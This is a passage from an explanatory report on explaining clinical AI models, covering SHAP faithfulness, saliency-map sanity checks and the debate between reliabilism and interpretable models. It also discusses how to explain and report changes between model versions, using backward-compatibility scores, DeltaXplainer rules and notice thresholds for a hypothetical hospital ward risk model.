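Researchers can also test faithfulness in language models by altering a model's internal features directly and measuring the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features. SHAP's ranking of their importance correlated modestly with the measured effects, at roughly 0.26 to 0.28. SHAP showed no significant agreement with the measurements on whether a feature pushed the output up or down. A nurse could not use an explanation that was this unreliable about direction, since she would not know if a reading had raised or lowered the score.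 But the result concerns internal features of a language model, and SHAP may do better on a small set of hospital readings.

### The sanity checks of 2018 and what came after

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a neural network's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two well-known tests of these maps that change the model instead of the input. The first replaces the network's learned parameters with random values, starting with the layers nearest the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change substantially as a result. The second trains networks on images with shuffled labels and compares their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

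Simple gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which produces cleaner-looking pictures, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. With some other methods, the numbers changed but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues therefore warned against judging these maps by eye.

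Later work found problems with these checks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that when an image contains a single digit on a blank background, even an untrained network may produce a map that highlights the digit. Similar maps from trained and untrained networks are then weak evidence about the method. They built new tasks, such as naming one object in a picture that also contained an irrelevant one. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained and untrained networks clearly differed. Both methods they tried passed the check, so they suspected it was too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

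*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that random noise gets excellent scores on the parameter check, because noise changes every time. Binder, Weber and colleagues also found that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the later layers are randomised. If the early layers filter out a patch of grass, for example, the patch still won't affect the output. When they covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient methods that had outperformed it in 2018.

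*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats both checks as necessary, but notes that a method can pass them and be useless for a particular task. Given Binder and colleagues' work, even a poor score needs interpretation. A supervisor has good reason to suspect a method if its map does not change at all, but should not choose between two methods by comparing how much their maps change.

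### Five limitations

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques. The most basic is inaccuracy, meaning the explanation may not match how the model reached its output.

Explanations can also be unstable. If a patient's blood pressure rises by one point, the software may show a different input as the main driver even though the patient's score has barely changed. Sometimes the explanation method causes this, but if the model itself changes which inputs it relies on, even faithful explanations will be unstable.

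Poor generalisation means an explanation may not hold for a wider population. Even if lactate drove the ten alerts that the head of clinical safety reviewed, she cannot assume that it drives most alerts.

There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct and complete, which is why there are disputes over faithfulness tests and sanity checks.

A misleading explanation can look plausible, which is a particular problem for operators because they tend to judge an explanation by whether it makes medical sense. A nurse may accept a false explanation that names blood pressure and dismiss a true one that names the patient's bed number. But the true explanation is more valuable because it shows that the model is using something it should ignore.

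### Whether reliability makes explanation unnecessary

Given these weaknesses, some researchers argue that operators can do without explanations if a model has proved reliable. The argument runs as follows.

1. A person is justified in accepting an output if it comes from a reliable process.
2. Tests can show that a model is reliable even if nobody understands how it reaches its outputs.
3. Tests have shown that this model is reliable for cases like the present one.
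4. The operator is therefore justified in accepting its output without an explanation.

The first premise comes from computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek set out in 2018 for computer simulations. Its supporters judge whether a system is reliable by its technical design, its use of established scientific knowledge, and its acceptance in scientific and public communities. Medicine gives the argument some support, since doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing how it works.

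Ghassemi and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion about health care in 2021. They argued that an account of how a model reached a diagnosis does not show that the doctor should accept the diagnosis, and that rigorous validation does more for safety than the explanations available at the time.

Reliabilism also includes a rule for disagreements between a person and a model, which is to defer to whichever is more reliable. Hatherley replies that it is often unclear which is more reliable. Claims that a model outperforms experts have often proved exaggerated, and the comparison can vary between patient groups.

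Suppose the ward model detects 90% of deteriorating patients and nurses detect 85%, but among patients with kidney disease the model detects 70% and nurses 80%. For a patient with kidney disease, a nurse seems to have reason to trust her own judgment over the model's. But if the patient is also over 80, and the model does better than nurses in that age group, one comparison favors the nurse and the other favors the model. The hospital could compare results for patients who are over 80 and have kidney disease, but it may have had too few of them to tell whether the model or the nurses do better.

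This reply disputes only the third premise. That premise is harder to establish for adaptive systems, since the hospital may have gathered most of its evidence on versions it no longer uses. The argument would be much stronger if a model's current version clearly outperformed nurses in every relevant group.

An explanation could help with individual errors. Suppose someone types a lactate of 40 instead of 4.0. The model's overall record already includes the usual number of typing errors, so it gives a nurse no particular reason to doubt this patient's score. An explanation that lists lactate as the main driver of the score would lead her to the mistake.

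People also want explanations for more than deciding whether to accept an output. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that trust in AI-based science does not require full transparency, but that SHAP and LIME can help developers check whether a model's decisions are morally and socially acceptable. An accurate lending model, for example, could still rely on grounds that the law forbids.

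### The defence of approximate explanations

SHAP, LIME and saliency maps are post hoc explanations, which software produces for a trained model that people cannot interpret directly. Critics object that these explanations only approximate what the model does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original.

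Her argument is convincing against a simple model meant to stand in for a complex one, but less convincing against a claim about a single output. The statement that this patient would have scored 30 with a typical lactate is exactly true, even though it does not reproduce the model.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025; published in the *Hastings Center Report*, 2026) argue that even approximate explanations are worth having. People learn a good deal from simplified scientific models that are literally false. Similarly, an approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how an output will change if a reading changes, and so decide how much weight to give that output.

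They also argue that explanations can make doctors more accurate, citing a study in which saliency maps improved the detection of lung lesions by 4.7 percentage points. But they acknowledge that in other experiments, explanations made the combined performance of people and AI worse.

Theunissen and Browning (2022) also argue, in *Putting explainable AI in context*, that a doctor who has to defend a decision can use an explanation as part of her evidence, alongside the system's track record and what they call institutional explanations. These cover matters such as why the hospital should trust the company that built the system and what the company did to avoid bias.

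Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors' own explanations often fail to match how they reached a judgement, yet other people rely on them. The comparison is only partly fair, because a colleague can ask a doctor further questions, as Hatherley observes in his article on updates, but can't question a list of SHAP values in the same way. The defence is strongest when the operator can check the explanation herself, for example by repeating a blood test.

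### Models that people can read directly

Rudin proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. In a decision tree, the user follows a series of if-then rules to the output. A generalised additive model calculates a separate amount for each input and adds them up.

A purely additive version of the ward model would start at 10, add 20 points for the patient's blood pressure and 10 for his lactate, and give a score of 40. He would get no alert, because the model cannot represent the extra danger of the combination. The developer could fix this with a further term that adds 20 points when blood pressure is low and lactate is high. The score would then be 60, and the nurse could see how many points came from each measurement and how many from the combination. The software would not need to estimate these amounts, because they are the ones the model adds to calculate the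 score.

A model's output gets harder to explain as the model grows. Twenty inputs form 190 possible pairs, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once. A simpler model may be less accurate, although the loss varies and some regulators doubt that there always is one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers should have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under varied conditions. If an additive model detected 91% of deteriorating patients on a ward and a neural network detected 92% with the same number of false alarms, the hospital might reasonably prefer the simpler additive model.

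Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, claims that even language models can be made interpretable with little loss of performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model Steerling-8B, which has a layer of human-readable concepts just before the output. The layer's contributions add up exactly to the score the model gives each possible next word. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments at different scales, the performance lost by adding the concepts did not grow as the models got larger.

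Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 work on sanity checks, co-wrote the paper. The results are the company's own. The exact sums cover only the last step of the calculation, so a user can see that a concept raised the probability of a word, but not how the earlier layers detected that concept in the text. Some of the output also passes through a channel for information that no named concept captures.

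## Explaining how a new version differs from the old one

The nurse's third question was what changed between the March and April versions of the ward model. The two versions gave scores of 72 and 48 to two men with identical readings, so the difference came from the update.

### Update opacity

Hatherley calls this difficulty update opacity. It occurs when a model's current version and an earlier one give different outputs for the same input, and experts who inspect the model cannot explain why in general. This test is demanding because an expert who can account for one patient's score still fails it if she cannot explain how the two versions score similar patients.

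An explanation of the April version alone does not show what the update changed. Suppose the software reports that the April score starts at 10, and that blood pressure adds 22 points and lactate 16, for a total of 48. The March score of 72 might also have started at 10, with blood pressure adding 24 points and lactate 38, or blood pressure adding 46 and lactate 16. The April explanation would be the same in either case. If the drop came mainly from lactate, the update may be sensible, for instance because the laboratory has a new analyser that gives higher readings than the old one. If it came from blood pressure, the model has become less sensitive to a classic danger sign.

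Hatherley concludes that post hoc explanations cannot reduce update opacity. That holds for explanations that cover only the current version, but someone who has kept the old version can run the same explanation software on both and compare the results. He also suggests that models people can read directly could eliminate the problem. Someone comparing two additive models could see that lactate's points had fallen from 38 to 16, but not why retraining had lowered them.

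Ferrario and Hatherley set a lower standard. On their reading, a user can "say why" if she understands enough to identify the main basis of the discrepancy, tell others about it and act appropriately. She may be unable to do this because nobody kept the old version or a record of the change, because the record is in a technical file she cannot open during a shift, or because she can open it but finds it too technical to use.

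Two versions can also differ in ways that don't involve the model's parameters. If the hospital raises the alert threshold from 60 to 65, or the software starts filling in missing blood results differently, the same patient can get a different alert from an unchanged model. An expert who compared only the parameters of the two versions would find no difference.

### Whether people and guidelines get an easier test

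One objection to requiring an explanation of what changed is that it demands more of software than of people. A specialist may give different advice this year without telling colleagues what changed her mind. Committees regularly revise clinical guidelines for diseases such as diabetes, and many doctors follow the new guidelines without knowing the reasons for the changes.

Hatherley replies that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the advice to health workers on protective equipment kept changing without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful. But he argues that unexplained changes are more concerning in models than in people. A specialist can answer questions about why her advice has changed. Her judgement is also less likely to shift dramatically when she learns a little more, and she affects fewer decisions than a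 model, which may influence millions.

This reply works better for specialists than for guidelines, because a national guideline can affect as many patients as a model does, and nobody can ask a document questions. But doctors can usually read the guideline committee's published reasons for a change, and they can at least compare the old wording with the new. They may not be able to do either when a neural network is updated.

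Doctors can reasonably follow a revised guideline without having studied the evidence, because they know that someone else has. Similarly, a nurse does not need to understand every update to a model before using it, as long as someone responsible for the model does.

### Counting new errors

A developer can also make the updates themselves less disruptive. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) borrows an idea from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. The paper gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate, but she doesn't know that it makes its errors on elderly patients.

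Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x)),

where h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one, and A is 1 if the output for case x is right and 0 if it is wrong. A new error is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

Suppose the vendor tests the ward model on 1,000 past patients, and the old version gets 900 of them right. Two candidate replacements each get 930 right.

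| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases right | 930 | 930 |
| Old successes kept | 855 | 880 |
| Compatibility score | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| New errors | 45 | 20 |
| Old errors corrected | 75 | 50 |
| Old errors remaining | 25 | 50 |

Both candidates make 70 errors, so they are equally accurate. But 45 of candidate A's errors are on patients for whom the nurses had learned to expect a right answer, compared with 20 of candidate B's. Candidate A offsets these extra errors by correcting 25 more of the old version's mistakes than candidate B does.

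With a score of 0.95, Candidate A preserves hardly more of what the nurses have learned than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would. The old version made only 100 errors, so a candidate that is right about 930 patients must keep at least 830 of the old successes, which gives a score of at least 0.92. If its errors were unrelated to the old version's, it would keep about 93% of the old successes. A supervisor should compare a compatibility score with the new version's accuracy before judging it high.

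Bansal and colleagues measured how compatible updates are when developers don't try to make them so. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data ranked cases better every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a logistic regression for hospital deaths. Its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the updated model got wrong 60% of the cases that the earlier one had got right. Routine updates may well score higher, because a quarter's worth of new records is a much smaller change.

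### Training for compatibility

Developers normally train a model by minimising its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. This ordinary loss, L, ignores the previous version. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty called dissonance, D:

new loss = L + λ · D.

D equals L for a case that the old version got right and zero for any other case. The developer chooses the weight λ. Suppose the new version gives the right answer a probability of 60%, so that L is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. With λ set to 2, the case's total loss, L + λD, is 1.53 if the old version got it right and 0.51 if it did not. Training therefore puts more weight on avoiding new errors than on correcting old ones.

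Training a new version to be compatible with the old one can make it less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that a heavier weight on compatibility forces the new version towards the old one's predictions. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility clearly reduced performance. Bansal and colleagues also tried penalties that made the new version imitate the old version's probabilities. These did worse because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

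Suppose a heavy weight produces a candidate C that is right about 895 of the patients the old version got right, but only 915 patients overall. It makes 5 new errors, 15 fewer than candidate B, but 15 more errors in total than B. Candidate C could still be the better choice if nurses catch most of the errors they have learned to expect and few of the new ones. Bansal and colleagues found in an experiment that people performed worse after an incompatible update, even though the model had become more accurate. But the hospital would need figures on how often its own nurses catch each kind of error.

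Compatibility may also limit how far an update can correct for drift, as Hatherley warns. If the training records go back several years, for example, the compatibility penalty discourages changes to answers that were right under treatments the hospital no longer uses.

### What the score leaves out

The score weights every new error equally, so a missed deterioration counts the same as a false alarm, and 20 errors scattered across the hospital count the same as 20 errors on patients with kidney disease.

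The compatibility score also does not account for what operators believed before the update. Bansal and colleagues define a "locally compatible" update as one that adds no errors in cases where a particular user trusts the system. If the nurses already double-check the model's output for every kidney patient, new errors there may do little harm. The compatibility score covers all cases because the developer of a widely used product cannot easily track each user's beliefs.

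Someone has to know the right answers to calculate the score. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection with no universally agreed definition or test. Two hospitals that define sepsis differently could calculate different scores for the same update.

Finally, the score covers only outputs, which can stay the same while the reasons for them change. Suppose the July update still gives a score of 60 to the patient with low blood pressure and high lactate, but changes the scores for partial sets of readings.

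| Readings the software includes | Before July | After July |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Blood pressure alone | 30 | 15 |
| Lactate alone | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |

Before the update, the Shapley contributions were 30 points for blood pressure and 20 for lactate. After the update, they are (5 + 30)/2 = 17.5 points for blood pressure and (20 + 45)/2 = 32.5 for lactate. The patient still gets his alert, so the update is compatible in his case.

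The change affects other patients too. Suppose a man has low blood pressure and his blood test is not back yet, so the software uses a typical lactate value. The old version would score him 30 and the new one 15. Neither score triggers an alert, but a nurse who visits patients in order of their scores will reach him later. A faulty lactate analyser would also distort more scores than before. A nurse who is used to repeating the blood pressure measurement when she doubts an alert should now check the blood sample first.

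### Contrasting two real patients

Hatherley proposes "bi-factual" explanations, which compare two real cases, whereas counterfactual explanations compare a real case with an imagined one. Bi-factual explanations answer questions such as why the March version gave one man 72 and the April version gave a similar man 48. Hatherley takes the idea from work by the computer scientist Tim Miller and notes that researchers have done little to develop software for it.

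The comparison is simple if the two men's readings are identical. If they differ, part of the gap comes from the patients and part from the update, and someone has to run both patients through both versions to work out how much each contributes. Suppose the second man's lactate was slightly lower, and the March version would have given him 64. Then 8 points of the 24-point gap come from the patients and 16 from the update. But if the April version would have given the first man 52, one could equally attribute 4 points to the patients and 20 to the update. The Shapley value averages the two calculations, which gives 6 points for the patients and 18 for the update.

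Hatherley expects bi-factual explanations to share the weaknesses of other post hoc explanations, and to give a busy doctor more to read.

An update can also invalidate explanations people have already received. A bank might tell an applicant that she would get a loan if she earned £45,000, then retrain its model and refuse her at that salary. *ReasonX* (2026) presents software that can compare such advice across versions. In one demonstration, its developers split a set of income data in half and trained a small decision tree on each half, to imitate a model before and after a minor retraining. For the same person, some of the changes that would have reversed the decision under one tree did not fully reverse it under the other. The software could also search for changes that satisfied the conditions of both trees. This would let the bank give advice that survived the update, but only if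 it already had the new version at the time.

### Subtracting one explanation from another

Another approach is to calculate each input's contribution under both versions and subtract. For the patient whose score stayed at 60, the result is −12.5 points for blood pressure and +12.5 for lactate.

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, tested this on 45 pairs of models, using five common types of model and three small datasets on breast tumours, wines and handwritten digits. The two models in each pair differed in their settings or method of calculation. None of the pairs included a model retrained on newer records, which is what the hospital gets every quarter.

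Some of the changes should have made no real difference, such as a faster way of searching the same data. For five of these pairs of versions, the method correctly found the same ten leading inputs in both and no mismatch with the outputs. For larger changes, Hemmat and Fatemi checked whether the contributions shifted most in the cases where the outputs did. In one tumour model the correlation was 0.998. This is encouraging, but it covers only the size of the shifts and does not show that the method picked out the right inputs. If the contributions shifted from blood pressure to lactate while the score stayed at 60, the correlation would fall even though the shift is real.

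The method of attribution also matters. Hemmat and Fatemi replaced one input at a time with an average value and recorded how far the output fell. This is quicker than calculating Shapley values, but the resulting contributions need not add up. For the ward patient, removing blood pressure lowered the score by 40 points before July and by 30 afterwards, while removing lactate lowered it by 30 before and 45 afterwards. The changes of −10 and +15 add up to 5 points, even though the score has not moved. Such mismatches were large for the random forests in the study, averaging 29.6, compared with an average total shift in contributions of 36.2. Hemmat and Fatemi treat a large mismatch as a warning that the simple additive account may be unreliable.

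Subtracting one explanation from another also combines their errors. If estimates of lactate's contribution typically vary by 5 points from one run to the next, the difference between two versions will typically vary by about 7. The vendor can estimate how much variation to expect by explaining the same version twice. The vendor also has to use the same comparison patients for both versions.

A model that updates continuously has no separate old and new versions to compare, but staff can track each input's average contribution from month to month. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, cite earlier research that follows feature importance over time. If lactate's average contribution rises, the model may have changed, or the ward may have more patients with high lactate. Running each month's model on the same fixed set of patients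 would distinguish between these explanations.

### Rules for where two versions disagree

An operator may care more about which patients the update affects than about contributions. Rida and colleagues built DeltaXplainer, a method for describing those patients. It runs both versions on the combined training data and labels each case according to whether the versions agree. It then trains a decision tree on these labels and turns the branches that predict disagreement into rules. For the ward model, a rule might be "over 75, with a lactate between 2 and 4". The method does not need access to either version's internals.

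Rida and colleagues tested the method on random forests, using artificial data on loan applications and real data on electricity prices and forest cover. They altered part of the data to imitate drift and retrained the model. The method did well when they shifted some inputs abruptly. On the electricity data, an average of 7.5 rules covered 82% of the disagreements between the old and new models, and 86% of the cases the rules flagged were real disagreements. On the loan data, one rule described high earners over the age of 109, which makes sense only because the shift had pushed ages far outside their normal range.

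Subtler changes were much harder to describe. When Rida and colleagues added slight noise to the electricity data, two rules covered only 25% of the disagreements on average. When they shuffled values instead, the unrestricted method produced about 550 rules, which still covered only about half of the disagreements. Requiring each rule to cover more cases shortened the list, but on the noisy data the strictest settings produced no rules. An empty list therefore doesn't mean that nothing has changed. Ordinary quarterly updates may resemble the noisy data more than the abrupt shift.

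Even a good rule does not show which version is right. DeltaXplainer's labels do not record the direction of a disagreement either, so the nurse would not know whether patients over 75 now get more alerts or fewer. The hospital can easily find this out by running both versions on the patients a rule covers, but it needs outcomes to tell which version is right. Rida and colleagues did not test whether people understood the rules and list this as future work.

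### Showing the versions side by side

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested people, though in a simple game. Participants watched a software agent move around a grid, where it gained or lost points for collecting coloured balls and lost points for touching lava. Five times, they corrected its moves and the program offered a new version that best matched their corrections. The new version was sometimes worse, and Solomon and colleagues told participants so.

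One group of participants only received a notice that the agent had changed. The other groups watched the old and new versions play side by side, on the grid they had just corrected, on a random grid, or on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most. Participants who saw the largest score difference were significantly better at judging whether an update had helped. The demonstrations also counteracted a tendency to assume that feedback always improves the agent.

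A hospital could do something similar by showing nurses the ten patients whose scores changed most. But Solomon and colleagues knew the correct score for every game, so they could choose the most revealing grid. The hospital would often have to choose patients before it knew their outcomes. The largest changes may also be unrepresentative. If an update corrects one large mistake and adds 45 ordinary ones, a nurse who sees only the correction will overrate the update.

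### Locating a change and explaining it

Rules and side-by-side demonstrations show the nurse which patients are affected, so she can be more careful with them, but they don't show her why the versions differ. Subtracting contributions can help explain this if the contributions are faithful. For example, learning that lactate now adds 22 fewer points explains why this patient's score fell from 72 to 48. That explanation might meet Ferrario and Hatherley's standard for a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor, but it doesn't meet Hatherley's stricter definition unless it also holds for patients in general.

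None of these methods explains why retraining changed the model, and there may often be no medical reason. Rida and colleagues point out that the same data can produce many models that perform about equally well but rely on different patterns. The vendor can check for this by retraining the April version on the same records in a different order. If only 15 of candidate A's 45 new errors recur, the other 30 probably result from chance in training, not from changes in patients or treatments.

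For changes that persist, the vendor can test a suspected cause by removing it. If it suspects that training on the records of patients whom nurses treated in time led the model to ignore low blood pressure, it could retrain the model several times without those records and see whether blood pressure regains its points. This would give the head of clinical safety much better evidence about the cause than comparing the two finished versions, but she would have to ask the vendor to run the test because the hospital cannot retrain the model itself.

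## Which changes to report, and to whom

Even when the vendor knows how the April version differs from the March one, somebody has to decide whether to tell the nurse. If she hears about every change, including new software libraries and corrected data formats that make no difference to her patients, she may stop reading the messages. If she hears nothing, she keeps relying on what she learned from the old version. Stopping all updates would avoid both problems, but then nobody could correct the model for drift.

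Ferrario and Hatherley propose reporting only "materially relevant" changes, those that affect how far people should rely on the system. Their starting point is the EU's AI Act, which already requires a new conformity assessment for the largest changes. For smaller changes, they borrow a method from software engineering, where teams routinely compare a new model's measurements with the old model's and act when the difference passes a threshold.

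### A rule for sending notices

Before deployment, the provider draws up a profile of the system, which lists measurements and a fixed way to take each one. The measurements can cover accuracy, security, resistance to drift and how well human oversight works. Ferrario and Hatherley say that no single method determines which measurements to include, so the provider has to document and justify its choices.

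The provider then sorts the possible results into a few levels. In Ferrario and Hatherley's simplest example, the profile contains only accuracy, and boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9 create three levels. A system whose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.91 stays in the top level. If accuracy falls to 0.89, the system drops a level and somebody has to respond, for instance by restoring the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer levels to a continuous scale because small fluctuations should not trigger a reassessment. But a system whose accuracy hovers around 0.9 would still keep crossing the boundary.

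The last step deals with updates that leave the level unchanged. After each update, the provider calculates the distance between the current measurements and those taken at deployment. A simple way is to add up the absolute differences:

Δ = Σ |mₖ(now) − mₖ(deployment)|,

where mₖ is the k-th measurement in the profile. If Δ is greater than a threshold ε, the provider sends a notice. The threshold has to be low enough for people to hear about a change while the system is still within its level. Ferrario and Hatherley compare this to a machine that vibrates more than it used to. It still runs, but its engineers want to know.

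### A stroke case

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with a hypothetical system that advises emergency doctors on suspected strokes. It uses brain scans, the patient's age, a stroke severity score and the time since symptoms began to recommend on-site treatment, transfer to a specialist centre, or monitoring. The doctors have no time to question the model or read technical documents, so they depend on their experience of how it behaves.

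After eight months, new firmware on the hospital network's scanners causes drift. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. The AUROC improves slightly, and the system stays in its top level. But it now recommends transfer more often for some older patients with moderate severity scores. Its advice also flips more often in borderline cases, and experienced staff notice a different pattern of alerts at night.

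Ferrario and Hatherley would put a banner on the triage screen with the date of the update and the warning "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". A doctor who taps the banner would see which recommendations had changed, for whom and in which direction. The direction is the most useful fact, but a doctor with no time to tap would miss it. A banner saying that the system now recommends transfer more often for these patients would be just as short.

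The case also shows a gap in accountability. Four days after the update, a registrar (a doctor still in specialist training) keeps under observation a patient who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The registrar does not know that the system has changed for older patients. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the registrar had the information he needed.

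Under the proposal, the provider would send a notice, the hospital would acknowledge it, and the registrar would learn of the change from his screen. If the provider judged a change to be below the threshold and sent no notice, it would be responsible for that judgement, and a reviewer could examine it later.

Ferrario and Hatherley conclude that users who have acknowledged a notice rely on the system appropriately in their subsequent decisions. That conclusion is too strong, because an acknowledgement shows only that somebody pressed a button. A registrar might dismiss the notice without reading it between two patients, and the provider and the hospital could then use the logged acknowledgement to blame him.

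They also assume that the stroke update would exceed the threshold. It might not if the profile contained only overall measures such as the AUROC, which barely moved. The provider would have to include a measure such as the transfer rate among older patients.

### The rule applied to the ward model

Suppose the March version of the ward model is the first one the hospital used, so its measurements are the baseline. The top level requires a sensitivity of at least 0.90 overall and 0.80 for patients over 75, and a specificity of at least 0.85.

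| Measure | March (baseline) | April | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Specificity | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity for patients over 75 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Total distance | | | 0.09 |

The April version stays in the top level, but the distance of 0.09 exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the vendor sends a notice. Without the measure for patients over 75, the distance would be 0.02 and the vendor would send nothing, even though the model now misses 16 of every 100 older patients who deteriorate, up from 9. Overall sensitivity rose because the model got better at detecting deterioration in younger patients. If three in ten deteriorating patients are over 75, the model now detects about 98% of the younger ones, up from 94%.

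The vendor can guard against this by measuring more subgroups. It can also measure how many patients get a different alert from the new version, since an update can replace old errors with new ones without changing any average. But the distance is the sum of the differences, so adding measures to the profile produces more notices. Ten measures that each move by 0.01 give a distance of 0.10, and the vendor would have to send a notice with no particular change to report. Setting a separate threshold for each measure avoids this and shows which change the notice should describe.

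Small subgroups cause false triggers. Suppose the vendor tests each version on a different set of 100 deteriorating patients over 75, and the true sensitivity stays at 91%. The two measured sensitivities will still differ by more than 5 percentage points about one time in six. Running both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more reliable.

The simple sum also treats improvements and losses alike. Ferrario and Hatherley let the provider give losses more weight. If losses counted double, the April update would have a distance of 0.16. Large improvements still deserve a notice, because nurses who don't know about them will keep double-checking outputs that no longer need it.

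### Which version to compare with

A baseline fixed at deployment can trigger the same notice repeatedly. In an illustration by Ferrario and Hatherley, the third, fourth and fifth updates all exceed the threshold. If the ward model's July version performs exactly like the April one, its distance from the March version is still 0.09, and the nurses get a second notice about a change they already know about.

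A fixed baseline can also suppress a notice that people need. Suppose instead that sensitivity for patients over 75 rose from 0.84 to 0.91 in April. The nurses read the notice and start to trust the model with older patients. In July an update takes the figure back to 0.84. This matches the March version, so the vendor sends no notice, and the nurses keep trusting a model that has become worse again. The same thing happens when a supervisor restores the original version.

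Comparing each version with the one just before it would solve both problems but miss gradual change. If sensitivity for older patients fell by 0.02 every quarter, no single update would exceed the 0.05 threshold, but sensitivity would fall by 0.08 in a year. A better baseline is the version described in the last notice people received. In this example, the third update would bring the total fall to 0.06, trigger a notice, and become the new baseline.

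This moving baseline should apply only to notices. The hospital still needs a fixed baseline for deciding whether a version is good enough to release, because small losses can otherwise add up unchecked. The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends testing each new version against both the original and the last modified version. A vendor that keeps its old versions can add the last announced version to the same test.

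No single baseline suits everyone on the ward. A nurse who joined in May, for example, never saw the April notice, so the model's current weaknesses should stay on display after the notice disappears. The vendor applies the rule only when it releases an update, so the rule does not cover drift between updates. The hospital could run the same comparison every month, whether or not the model has changed.

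### What each person needs to know

For each version, a vendor can write an update card, a short standard record of what changed, and show different parts of it to different people. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest covering changes in performance, especially for subgroups, and changes in behaviour, such as how often the system makes each recommendation. A card can also list new known failures and give the reason for the update in plain language. Ferrario and Hatherley want the parts linked but separate, so that a nurse can read just a banner while an auditor can also read the technical annexes.

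The operator needs to know which patients the change affects, in which direction, and what to do differently. For the April update, the nurse's notice might read:

> The risk score was updated on 1 April. It now misses 16 in 100 patients over 75 who deteriorate, up from 9. A score below 60 is less reassuring for patients over 75. If you are worried, that is reason enough to call a doctor, whatever the score. Tapping this notice shows examples.

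She needs this when she opens the record of a patient over 75. If the notice appears only when she logs in, she may have forgotten it by the time she reaches that patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how much timing mattered for AI Consult, software that reviews clinicians' notes at the health-care provider Penda. In early tests, its advice often arrived after the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient, which were then awkward to take back. Penda changed the software to check the notes whenever the clinician moved out of certain fields of the record.

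The supervisor needs her notice before the release, while she can still refuse the update. She needs the figures, the number of cases behind them, and her options:

> Version 2 is ready for release on 1 April after routine quarterly retraining. Overall sensitivity rose from 93% to 94% and specificity from 88% to 89%. For patients over 75, sensitivity fell from 91% to 84%, with both versions tested on the same 400 deteriorating patients. Version 2 meets all limits but exceeds the notice threshold. We need your decision by 25 March on whether to release it, hold it, or release it with the nurses' manual score for patients over 75. Version 1 remains available.

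She might well hold back this update. The rule determines only whether people are told about a change, and warning nurses about older patients is a poor substitute for a model that works for those patients.

An auditor checks afterwards whether the vendor and the hospital did what they should have done. He needs enough detail to reconstruct each decision, including any decision not to send a notice:

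> Version 2 of the ward model was released at 06:00 on 1 April. It was trained on admissions up to 31 December, and its distance from version 1 is 0.09, above the threshold of 0.05. The head of clinical safety approved the release on 24 March. Notice was sent to 240 nurses on 1 April, and 212 had acknowledged it by 8 April. The test report and version 1 have been archived.

The supervisor can also use this record to see that 28 nurses have not acknowledged the notice. The sister hospital needs its own cards because its copy of the model may have changed differently.

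### Existing duties to inform users

In December 2024, the FDA recommended what the labelling, including the instructions for use, should tell users of devices with a predetermined change control plan. The labelling should say that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After a change, the manufacturer should describe the change, any differences in performance and any known problems the update fixed. It should also summarise the device's current performance and the supporting evidence, and say how users will learn of changes, for instance through a version history.

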